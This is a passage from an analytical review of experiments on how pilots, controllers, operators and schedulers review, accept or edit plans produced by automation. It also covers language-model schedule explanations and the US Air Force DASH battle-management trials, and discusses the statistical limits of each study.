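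Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists at work usually feel hurried by the number of cases waiting, not by a countdown on each case. Participants in these experiments had no backlog to manage, and time saved on one decision did not carry over to the next.

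## Simulator experiments with pilots, controllers and plant operators

Professionals in a simulator have to keep an aircraft, an airspace sector or a power plant running while they judge the machine's proposals. They can also draw on professional knowledge, such as which instructions make sense during a descent. But some of these studies have fewer than ten participants.

### Pilots who approve a clearance

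A clearance is an instruction or permission from air traffic control, for example to descend to a certain altitude. Controllers can send clearances over a data link, and cockpit software can load them directly into the flight computer, so the pilot only has to approve the result.

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots in this position make informed decisions. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different problem, either in a clearance or in how the automation carried it out.

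The pilots often missed the problem and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing that it had carried out a clearance wrongly, and were most likely to miss these errors when it did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter (1999) set out the types of problem in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, a conference paper on the same questions. They call all these problems "conflicts", although they do not mean conflicts between aircraft.

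| Where the problem lies | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Clearance | It breaks another flight constraint or a regulation |
| Clearance | It is impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Automation | It does less than the pilot expects |
| Automation | It does more than the pilot expects |
| Automation | It does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way |

Most of the clearance problems that Olson and Sarter call "goal conflicts" are closer to feasibility faults than to goal faults. A pilot can detect the impossible descent by comparing two altitudes. The automation's errors can be harder to find because the resulting plan may be consistent with everything in the computer. For example, when the Boeing 757 deletes altitude restrictions after a runway change, the new descent satisfies every constraint that remains.

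The pilots' results suggest that hurried professionals have the most trouble with plans that look complete. The evidence is limited because the comparison between types of problem is based on eight descents. If one of the automation's errors was unusually hard to spot, it would have lowered the detection rate for that whole type of problem.

Loading clearances automatically saves pilots from typing them, but it can remove a check. In a review of cockpit automation, Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which pilots with automatic loading knew less about the current state of their aircraft. They were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some intervened late or tried to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Pilots who enter an altitude by hand have to read it first, which may be why they noticed the error more often.

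### Looking only for what one expects

Pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments in the traditional way. According to Olson, they look at particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This helps them notice when an expected change is missing, because they are looking where it should appear, but it works badly when the automation makes both the expected change and another one.

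Suppose a dispatcher asks the planning software to delay train C by a minute. The software does so, but it also moves train B to another platform. The dispatcher looks up train C, finds the right time and approves the plan. Checking only for expected changes would have revealed a failure to delay C, but it does not reveal unexpected changes such as B's new platform.

A list of every change would help, because the operator would no longer have to guess where to look. Olson recommends using colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to important information, especially when pilots would otherwise have to switch pages to see it.

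In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it. Olson blames the layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. If only half the pilots opened the page (an invented figure) and three-quarters of those noticed the error, the overall detection rate would be about 38%. A perfect layout would raise it to 50%, while getting every pilot to open the existing page would raise it to 75%. Designers could do a similar calculation with real logs to decide which problem to fix first.

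Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data-link automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on too few pilots to justify basing staffing rules on it.

Trust also has effects that complacency does not explain. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a doctoral dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation detected fewer problems. Pilots who trust a controller may see little reason to question an instruction. The result for automation is surprising, because one would expect distrustful pilots to check more. Perhaps they used the automation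 less and so had a poorer idea of what it would do. Whatever the reason, making operators more suspicious of the software would not necessarily help them find its mistakes.

Pilots can also follow a bad plan because its flaw involves something the software does not consider. Olson cites an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) on a flight-planning aid that sometimes failed to consider where hazardous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions. Olson argues that such an aid can take away a pilot's authority in practice, even if the pilot is free to refuse, because the aid's calculations are too complex for a person to assess.

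### Controllers who refused their own solutions

The pilots accepted plans they should have rejected, but air traffic controllers in the MUFASA project, part of a European programme to modernise air traffic management, often rejected plans that would have worked.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, reports an experiment with 16 controllers, three of them trainees, at Ireland's Shannon control centre. It tested whether controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own way of solving conflicts between aircraft, a match Westin calls strategic conformance. Earlier projects had tried to build software that solves conflicts as a person would, but they could not guarantee that its solutions would match those of any individual controller. The MUFASA researchers avoided this problem by not using conflict-solving software.

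In the first week, each controller managed short traffic scenarios without advice. The researchers recorded how each one resolved the conflict in every scenario, then spent two weeks turning the recordings into "automated" advisories. When the controllers returned in the fourth week, half the advisories they received were replays of their own solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions. To stop the controllers recognising the scenarios, the researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

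Each advisory appeared with a beep and proposed a new heading, a new speed or both. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. An accepted advisory took effect at once, and a controller who rejected one could solve the conflict another way.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
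| Average time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Controllers accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or 65.8%. (Westin describes 16 advised scenarios per controller, which would give only 256 advisories, but the acceptance figures and percentages all fit a total of 512.) They accepted 75.0% of the advisories that replayed their own solutions from a few weeks earlier and 56.6% of the rest, which supports the idea that people prefer advice in their own style. Yet they still rejected 64 of the 256 replays.

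Westin later examined how consistent controllers are, using their unaided solutions from this experiment and two smaller ones. Individual controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind another, and whether to move one aircraft or both. They were inconsistent in details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. Controllers also disagreed with each other about how to solve the same conflict. A replay of a controller's own solution could therefore look wrong to that controller, who might have turned the aircraft left in the first week but preferred a right turn in the fourth.

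Changing the display could change a controller's preferences too. In one of the smaller experiments, nine trainees used either the original display or one that showed more about the relationship between the conflicting aircraft. They understood the more detailed display better, and when using it they solved more of the conflicts by changing speed, or speed and heading together. Their "own" solutions came from sessions with the original display, so the replays may no longer have matched what they wanted to do. An organisation that trains software on operators' past decisions could have the same problem when it introduces a new display.

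### What a refusal means

Every MUFASA advisory was workable and safe. By that standard, all 175 advisories that controllers did not accept would count as wrong rejections, a rate of about 34%. But it would be unfair to call them all mistakes, because the researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and had encouraged them to find the solution they preferred.

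Such refusals make it harder to interpret trials with planted faults. Suppose the faulty plans in a trial happen to look unfamiliar to controllers, while the sound ones resemble their own work. If controllers judge only by style and accept plans at the rates that Westin reports, they will accept 75% of the sound plans and 56.6% of the faulty ones. Their sensitivity is then

d′ = z(75%) − z(56.6%) ≈ 0.5.

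If faulty plans are more often written in an unfamiliar style, controllers who refuse plans because of their style would appear to have some ability to detect faults, even if they hadn't noticed any. Experimenters can prevent this by using the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar styles in the sound and faulty plans. They can also ask controllers after the trial why they refused a plan.

The same preference could make a faulty plan more dangerous if it matches the operator's own style. MUFASA did not test this because it had no faulty advisories, but Westin warns that such personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. A railway that judged its software by how often dispatchers approved its plans could therefore raise the approval rate by making the software imitate the dispatchers, even if the plans got no better.

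Controllers also accepted more advice in busy traffic (74.6%) than when there were fewer aircraft (57.0%). They responded slightly faster in busy traffic, in 5.1 seconds rather than 5.7, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. Westin suggests that the pressure of busy traffic stopped them from fully evaluating the advice. Some controllers said afterwards that when workload was high, they felt driven by the interface and cut short their own assessment of conflicts.

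The higher acceptance in the busy conditions may instead have been sensible, because advice is more useful to a busy controller, who may be right to accept a workable solution and move on to the next aircraft. The busy and quiet conditions also used different conflicts, two per condition, so the solutions may simply have been more attractive in the busy ones. To separate careless from sensible acceptance, researchers would need to include faulty advisories and see whether controllers also accepted more of those when busy.

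The experiment provides little evidence about what happens at the deadline. Half of it used management by consent and half used management by exception, and Westin combined the results after finding no difference between them. That is unsurprising, because the two arrangements differ only when time runs out, and the controllers seldom took the full 15 seconds.

### Showing professionals more of the machine's reasoning

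Student experiments with the vehicle task suggested that a more detailed display mainly helps people accept good advice. Results from studies with professionals are less consistent, partly because the studies use very different kinds of automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant's operation. In two of them, the displays showed what the automation attached to individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protective devices, was doing. This transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third, the automation took over the plant's operating procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but transparency did not produce the same benefit.

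Procedure automation is the closer match for an AI-generated plan, since both involve a series of actions. One line on a screen may be enough to show why a single valve has closed, but to follow an automated procedure, the crew has to know which step the machine has reached, what it will do next and whether the plant is still in the condition that the procedure assumes. This difference could explain the result, but so could the way the information was presented. Component information was built into the display of the plant, whereas procedure automation had its own displays, which crews had to relate to everything else.

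The extra time needed was more obvious among ship's officers. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four displays that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

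More transparency gave the navigators better situation awareness without increasing their workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simpler traffic. However, they took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. Complex traffic slowed them down whichever display they had.

These results can both be true because a clear explanation may make a navigator feel less burdened but still takes time to read. In the vehicle task, by contrast, students usually decided faster with more detail. They answered the same kind of question a hundred times or more and could learn which part of the display gave the answer. Navigators who see a new arrangement of ships each time have less chance to learn such a shortcut. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers against applying the same design principles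 to time-critical tasks without further thought.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared ways of explaining an algorithm's solutions to 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The algorithm searched for ways to resolve a conflict between aircraft and proposed the best one it found, judged by the duration of any remaining conflict, the length of the routes and the number of changes in direction. The plain display showed the new routes, the orders the controller would have to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other display added a heatmap that marked areas where an aircraft could safely go in green and areas where it could not in red.

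If the algorithm proposes a right turn, the controller can use the heatmap to check whether a left turn would also have been safe and how long the aircraft could wait before turning. But the heatmap shows only what the algorithm explored, so a danger left out of the algorithm's calculations would not turn an area red.

With the heatmap, participants said they were more willing to use the system, and a workload index calculated from their brain activity was lower. There was no significant difference in how much they thought the system would improve their work, or in a brain-activity measure meant to capture their acceptance of it.

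Neither positive result is strong. Their p-values were 0.048 and 0.034, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the four outcomes would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither result would meet. Each participant also contributed only one measured scenario per display, after a warm-up.

The questionnaire and the workload index both favoured the heatmap, but in interviews the experts ultimately favoured the plain display. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought it would be more useful for training and planning than for live control. Some also said that an AI proposal that differed from the controller's own could make the controller doubt their solution and delay a decision. These are opinions, so they don't show whether the heatmap would slow anyone down. The next experiment should measure decision time and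 whether controllers miss critical information, especially since the interviews and the ratings disagree.

### Few studies planted a fault

The experiments measured different parts of the operator's job, which makes it misleading to pool their results.

| Study | What the operators judged | Role of time | Rejection of faulty plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Sarter, 30 pilots | Clearances and automated actions, with one problem per descent | Researchers varied the time pressure | Measured through detection and intervention |
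| Westin, 16 controllers | Workable solutions to conflicts | 15 seconds per advisory | Not measurable |
| van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 navigators | An avoidance system's decisions and plans | Researchers measured time to comprehend | Not among the outcomes |
| Cartocci and colleagues, 21 controllers and students | An algorithm's best solution to a conflict | Sessions under 90 minutes | Not among the outcomes |

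Olson and Sarter's experiment is the only one in the table that directly tested whether professionals stop faulty plans and whether time pressure makes them worse at it. Better situation awareness might help navigators reject a bad manoeuvre, but it might also help them understand a good one, and these two benefits need to be measured separately. Willingness to use a system is an even less direct measure of whether people review its plans correctly.

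Thirty pilots is also a small number for estimating how often professionals miss faults. Each flew eight descents, giving 240 encounters with a problem. If decisions by the same pilot have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, these carry about as much information as 141 independent decisions. Split evenly between separate groups with ample and short time, that is about 70 per group, which would give only an even chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 44% in the running example. Comparing the same pilots under both conditions could give a better chance. Olson reports a statistically significant effect of time pressure, so the effect may have been larger than in the example, but significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the size of an effect.

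Eight problems in one session are far more than a pilot would normally meet, so the pilots had more reason to be suspicious than they would at work. They still missed many of the problems, which suggests that they might miss at least as large a share in normal flying. But pilots learn over months how a real system behaves, and those new to automatic loading may not yet know what to check.

Research that Olson reviews found that a second pilot catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar picture of the situation and the automation. For example, two reviewers who each miss 40% of faults would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, but 40% if they always missed the same faults. Counting the second pilot as an independent check would therefore overstate how many errors the crew would catch.

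The realism of a simulator depends on the task as well as the people in it. MUFASA's simulation ran at four times normal speed, with a futuristic display and no wind. All aircraft had to stay at the same altitude, so speed changes were one of the few options left, although controllers seldom use them for aircraft at cruising height. This restriction may have made it harder for controllers to apply what they knew, and may have led them to refuse some solutions that would have seemed natural in another setting.

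People may also review more carefully because they know someone is watching. Cartocci and colleagues' participants wore a headset with eight electrodes, and MUFASA's controllers could see a running performance score. The MUFASA researchers hid the true source of the advice and asked the controllers not to discuss the study with colleagues, but they couldn't hide that it was a study. As in the laboratory experiments, mistakes had little consequence for the participants.

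## Experiments on changing a schedule that a machine has made

An operator who finds a fault still needs a plan that works. Changing a schedule is harder to test than accepting or refusing it, because one edit can move the fault elsewhere, many repairs may be valid, and the operator may have time to finish only part of a repair.

### A repair that causes the next conflict

In the three-train example, the software proposes to admit A at 10:00, B at 10:04 and C at 10:07. B and C overlap for a minute, and the obvious edit is to move C to 10:08. Suppose a goods train, D, is due to enter the section from the far end at 10:11. In the original plan, C would have left just as D entered. After the edit, C doesn't leave until 10:12, so the operator has removed one overlap and created another. A screen that ends at 10:10 wouldn't show the new overlap.

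The operator has at least three valid repairs, assuming that each change needs a minute's notice:

| Repair | Cost | Latest time to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| A enters at 9:59 and B at 10:03 | None, if both trains are ready early | 9:58 |
| C enters at 10:08 and D at 10:12 | One minute each for C and D, and perhaps for trains behind D | 10:06 |
| C waits for D to pass and enters at 10:15 | Eight minutes for C | 10:06 |

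An operator who notices an overlap in the schedule late may no longer be able to choose a repair without drawbacks. Experimenters therefore have to compare each edit with the repairs that were still possible at that moment, rather than with the best theoretical plan.

With 20 seconds left, the operator might hold C at its signal without giving it a new time. This prevents the overlap but leaves the schedule unfinished. If experimenters score only complete plans, this operator gets the same score as one who did nothing. Scoring the plan at the deadline and again a few minutes later would distinguish the two.

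If the software has the right running times and the information about D, it can find all three repairs faster than a person. The operator can help by knowing, for example, that A's driver isn't on board yet, which rules out a 9:59 departure. An experiment on editing therefore needs to show whether people had useful knowledge that the software lacked, and whether they had time to use it.

### Understanding the schedule or the algorithm

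In manufacturing, a production schedule sets out which job runs on which machine and when. A common suggestion is to let software build the schedule and have people revise it when something changes. Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The role of algorithm and result comprehensibility of automated scheduling on complacency*, examined how the type of algorithm affects these revisions. They were concerned that even experts who know a machine's limits may adopt its proposals without questioning them.

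They distinguished between understanding the result and understanding the algorithm. A result is comprehensible if it fits the scheduler's expectations about how a display conveys information. People may read a schedule much as they listen to a colleague, assuming that everything in it has a purpose. For example, if the software leaves the track empty for five minutes, a dispatcher may assume that the gap is reserved for something and protect it, even if it is an accident of the calculation.

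Understanding the algorithm means knowing how the software arrived at the schedule, including any constraints hidden by the complexity of the calculation. Cegarra and Hoc found that people needed a result they could understand to achieve good production performance and avoid complacency. Trying to understand the algorithm took so much effort that it led to poor performance.

Checking a schedule can take a lot of effort even when the rule behind it is simple. Suppose the software always admits the waiting train with the shortest running time. A dispatcher can learn this rule in seconds, but checking why a train is tenth in the queue means working through the nine choices before it. At five seconds per choice, that takes 45 seconds before the dispatcher starts the repair. If the schedule has a familiar layout, an odd entry may stand out without this work. The reduced effort could explain why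 comprehensible results limited complacency.

Cegarra and Hoc related complacency to the quality of the rescheduling, but poor rescheduling doesn't always mean that someone trusted the machine too much. They may have distrusted the schedule, searched it thoroughly and still failed to find a good repair. The benefit came from how the schedule and algorithm presented the problem, so it doesn't show that people contributed facts the machine lacked.

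Making a schedule easier to understand does not have to make it less efficient. Pegler (2026) had people choose between two equally optimal ways of packing items to identify what makes a machine's solution interpretable. In the original three-train problem, the trains clear the section by 10:12 in all six possible orders. If nothing else matters, the software can use the order that the dispatcher finds easiest to follow without adding delay.

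### Expert rules and an optimiser on an aircraft carrier

Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, studied the rules of thumb that expert supervisors on aircraft carrier decks had built up over years. The US Navy had never written these rules down. Supervisors used them, without computer support, to revise the schedule quickly when equipment failed or an aircraft developed a fault.

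The researchers interviewed more than two dozen experienced naval personnel and identified nine rules, including making as few changes as possible, balancing the work between catapults, and landing an aircraft with a fuel leak early. To check the rules, they applied them to example problems and asked the experts whether they would have done the same.

They compared the rules with an integer linear program, a type of optimiser that treats each possible start time for each task as a yes-or-no choice. It looked for a feasible schedule that minimised

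total cost = sum of (aircraft priority × task completion time).

The optimiser took no more than half a second. In the test scenarios, its solutions were within about 2% of the optimum for the problem as the researchers had written it.

A single operator replanned with the rules in one condition and with the optimiser in the other. The researchers ran each of three scenarios 30 times per condition, with random variation in how long tasks took. The average mission times were similar:

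| Scenario | Expert rules | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Launch 20 aircraft after a catapult fails | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Land 20 aircraft, one with a fuel leak and one with a hydraulic failure | 55.5 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Land 18 aircraft, one with a fuel leak, and launch two more | 45.9 minutes | 47.2 minutes |

In the launch scenario, the optimiser used average arrival times for crew members and ignored where they actually were. Its plans kept the crew active for longer, but only by about a minute per person. Ryan and colleagues attribute the advantage of the rules to experts' knowledge of how crews move around the deck.

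In the scenario with both landings and launches, every change to the landing order added a small amount of time that the optimiser's calculation did not include. The optimiser changed the position of almost every aircraft but moved the one with the fuel leak forward by only one place. The rules put that aircraft first and moved each of those ahead of it back by one place. The experts' preference for few changes therefore avoided extra time that the optimiser had not counted.

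With 20 aircraft landing, the optimiser finished about a minute sooner but left less margin for error. It moved the aircraft with the fuel leak forward one place, while the rules moved it forward 11. Both satisfied the fuel limits. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the experts may be more cautious than necessary, because the optimiser's smaller margins did not seriously reduce safety in any scenario.

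That conclusion is uncertain because the experts' caution is partly meant to prevent rare accidents. If an accident happens in 1% of missions, there is only a 26% chance of seeing one in 30 runs. The Navy also had no detailed performance data for validating the simulation, although naval staff who reviewed it considered it accurate.

The deck kept running while the operator replanned, so delays had consequences. Experts had already condensed their knowledge into rules, which probably made it easier to use in a hurry than information they would have had to look up. However, the experiment doesn't show how well people edit an optimiser's schedule, because it compared two ways of replacing one. It also doesn't show how much supervisors differ, because all 30 runs used the same operator.

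### How often a planner should ask for a decision

In another series of experiments, operators supervised several uncrewed vehicles and could accept, reject or modify schedules made by an automated planner. The simulated team included two search aircraft, a surface vessel and an armed aircraft. Operators also identified targets, answered messages and approved weapon launches. They decided which tasks belonged in the plan, but the vehicles could swap tasks among themselves without the operator's approval.

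Cummings, Clare and Hart, in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested the effect of more frequent replanning. The planner could produce a new schedule within seconds, but it prompted operators only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. More frequent prompts worsened both human and system performance. Operators who worked with the planner performed better and had lower workload than those who ignored its prompts, but this doesn't prove that following the prompts helped, because operators who were coping well may have had more time to respond.

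Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let 29 operators adjust the interval between prompts to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, starting with a different interval each time.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of operators' average intervals |
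|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 | 93 seconds |

The medians exclude sessions in which operators turned the prompts off. Although operators could choose any interval, many stayed close to the starting value. Shorter starting intervals led to significantly lower system performance. The default setting an organisation chooses could therefore affect how well operators work, even if they are free to change it.

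One likely reason is that reviewing schedules takes time away from other duties. A 15-minute session fits 30 prompts at 30-second intervals but only seven at 120-second intervals. If each comparison took 15 seconds (an invented figure), the operator could spend seven and a half minutes reviewing schedules in the first case and under two minutes in the second.

Operators received intelligence by text message that the planner did not have, and they could use it to create new search tasks or reclassify targets. But frequent schedule reviews left them less time to read and act on those messages. The overall performance measures don't show how much this information improved the plans. A future trial could send messages that reveal a specific fault in the plan and record whether operators correct it in time.

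### Changing what the planner tries to achieve

Operators can also change a schedule indirectly by changing the planner's objective function, the formula it uses to compare possible plans. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this with the same vehicle simulation in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012). In one version, operators chose a single goal for the planner, and in another they could choose any combination of equally weighted goals.

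Being able to combine goals improved operators' situation awareness, gave them more spare mental capacity and reduced how often they changed the objective. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest in this version, but mission performance did not differ significantly. The flexibility may still be worthwhile if it leaves operators with more capacity for other work.

Changing the objective works only if the planner has the information the new objective requires. Setting the railway software to minimise missed connections won't help C's passengers if nobody has entered their connection.

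Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Forest and others, that shows how hard it can be to judge whether people have improved a plan. Six participants planned missions for uncrewed aircraft. Their instructions emphasised destroying valuable targets and finishing quickly, but some versions of the software let them change the weight of five factors, including risk and distance. The best plans, judged by target value and time alone, came from a version that did not let participants change the weights.

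Afterwards, participants explained that they had also considered risk and other factors. Their changes may have made the plans worse by the experimenters' standard but better by their own. Participants had up to 15 minutes to plan, so the result doesn't show whether people could express their priorities equally well in only seconds.

### Which constraints make rescheduling hard

NASA has studied scheduling by novices because astronauts on long missions may have to manage their own timetables. In *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues divided 31 participants into two groups. One group added activities to a partly filled schedule. The other received a full schedule and had to fit in new high-priority activities by moving or removing existing ones. The researchers, rather than a machine, had prepared the starting schedule, but the rescheduling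 task is much like editing a machine's plan.

Each test problem used one of four types of constraint, which applied to either 33% or 66% of the activities:

| Constraint | NASA example | Railway equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | An activity must take place between 9:00 and 10:30 | C must leave the section by 10:10 |
| Required resource | An activity needs communications to be available | A train needs electric power on its route |
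| Equipment claim | Two activities need the same treadmill | Two trains need the same track |
| Order | One activity must come before another | A must enter before B |

The software outlined violations in red, so participants didn't have to find them unaided. They still had to decide what to leave out, because there were more activities than the schedule could hold. Karasinski and colleagues scored the omissions as follows, with lower scores being better:

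score = 100 × share of high-priority activities omitted + 10 × share of medium-priority activities omitted + share of low-priority activities omitted.

The best possible plan omitted two low-priority activities and scored 0.25. Novices generally did well: in 226 of the 248 test problems, they scheduled every high- and medium-priority activity and omitted at most six low-priority ones. Schedules with equipment claims scored significantly worse than those with order constraints, and those with time windows tended to have more unused time. This suggests that a display for railway dispatchers should make it especially easy to see which trains need the same track and when each must use it.

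The researchers also ranked the problems by difficulty, based on the quality of the final schedule, time taken, violations and workload. More constraints made every type of problem harder for both groups. A companion paper, *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (2023), reported an experiment with 15 participants in which performance also declined when there were many constraints, although novices could probably manage a smaller number.

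Karasinski and colleagues then tested whether a computer could predict which problems people would find difficult. Their program made random scheduling choices 10,000 times for each condition, and they ranked the conditions by the quality of the resulting plans. The rank correlation between people and the program, calculated from the published rankings, is 0.80 for scheduling but −0.02 for rescheduling. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

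The program rated rescheduling with many time windows as the easiest condition, but it was the second hardest for people. Order constraints were hard for the program, which handled linked activities in random order and could not undo a bad choice. They were relatively easy for people, who probably moved linked activities together. This was one simple program, and a better one might predict human difficulty more accurately. Until one does, experimenters who want to set a realistic deadline for editing should measure how long people take.

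The experiment doesn't show what happens when novices run out of time, because the time they took was one of the outcomes. It also gives no evidence that people can improve schedules by using outside knowledge, since participants worked from the activities, priorities and constraints they were given.

### Advice about a schedule, in words

Software can also suggest a single change and leave the person to work out the rest. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, studied this with a game in which people assign kitchen tasks to virtual workers to complete four burger orders in as few steps as possible. After the chef leaves, the best strategy is to have the server, who is a slow cook, cook two of the burgers.

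In an earlier experiment with 1,011 participants, Bastani and colleagues gave some players that advice. In the final round, 19% of them found an optimal schedule, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups. But only 24–48% followed the advice, depending on the round. In another group, 83–88% followed a more intuitive but less effective suggestion that the server should cook once.

Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from 247 players who had received the better advice. Some ignored it because it seemed wrong, and others tried it but could not fit it into their strategy. Several followed it, finished more slowly and then gave up on it. Having the server cook twice could make the schedule worse unless the player also changed other assignments, just as moving train C without adjusting D could. The machine's advice was useful, but the player had to turn it into a complete plan, which could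 be difficult just before a deadline.

A language model might help by explaining the consequences of a proposed edit. In *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems leveraging the reasoning capabilities of large language models*, Powell and Riccardi (2025) tested GPT-4 and LLaMA on questions about swaps, increases and decreases in schedules where jobs pass through several machines. GPT-4's explanations were 59% accurate overall and LLaMA's were 35%, with little difference between small and large schedules.

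If an operator needed three correct answers before making an edit, and errors were independent, 59% accuracy would give only a 21% chance of getting all three. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to current models, but even 95% accuracy would raise that chance only to 86%. Operators would still need a quick way to check the answers, such as running the edited schedule through a constraint checker, although this would not catch goal faults.

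The same limitation matters when people edit plans written by language-model agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools. A trial should compare the agent's original plan, the person's edited version and the agent's own revision. Some participants should receive a relevant fact that the agent lacks, and the time limits should vary. If edits improve the plan only when people have that fact, the benefit comes from their knowledge. If that improvement disappears under the short limit, they did not have enough time to use what they knew.

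## Field exercises, validation trials and records from working systems

In field exercises, professionals use prototype planning software under a realistic workload. The largest recent series is the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), three experiments run in Las Vegas in 2025. The operators were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Software teams wrote new tools for them, and each experiment tested one step of the job.

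| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tools proposed | Possible and permitted actions against a target or other object | Weapon systems to use against a target | Sequences of actions that serve the commander's aim |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Published speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Plans in under a minute |
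| Published quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors on a par with people's | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

In the first sprint, battle managers worked through a combat scenario unaided and then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. The officer in charge said that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the aided runs always came second, some of the improvement could be due to practice. The operators had also spent the sprint helping the developers refine the tools, which few users of a finished product do.

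### Three hundred options per problem

In DASH 2, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An operator taking the problems in turn would have three minutes for each. At ten seconds per option (an illustrative figure), the operator could check 18 of the 300, so an option matters only if the software puts it near the top. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes ranked lists, often with reasons for the ranking. The validity of the top few options would therefore be more relevant to the operator's task than the validity of all 6,000.

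Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines in this sprint made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software took about eight seconds to generate ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. From Claude's numbers, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per plan. None of these figures includes the time an operator needs to find out whether a plan would work.

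Some recommendations would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor matched to a target in cloudy weather. Software can flag this as a feasibility fault if it has a rule that cloud blocks the sensor. Otherwise, only a person who knows the weapon and the forecast will notice it. For one vendor, 70% of recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90%. A programmer can easily remove faults that share a cause, but an operator who doesn't know about the cause can approve the same mistake repeatedly.

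### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the plans from the best tool in DASH 3 were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and only 48% of theirs were viable and tactically valid. The published accounts do not identify who rated the plans, what standard they applied, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. They also omit the number of plans, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

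Ohlund himself qualified the results in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% figure had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

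The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. Suppose seven tools each have a true validity of 90%, and judges rate 40 plans from each. The highest score will average about 96% by chance alone. DASH 3's winner may well have been better than the others, but establishing its true validity would require a second test on new problems.

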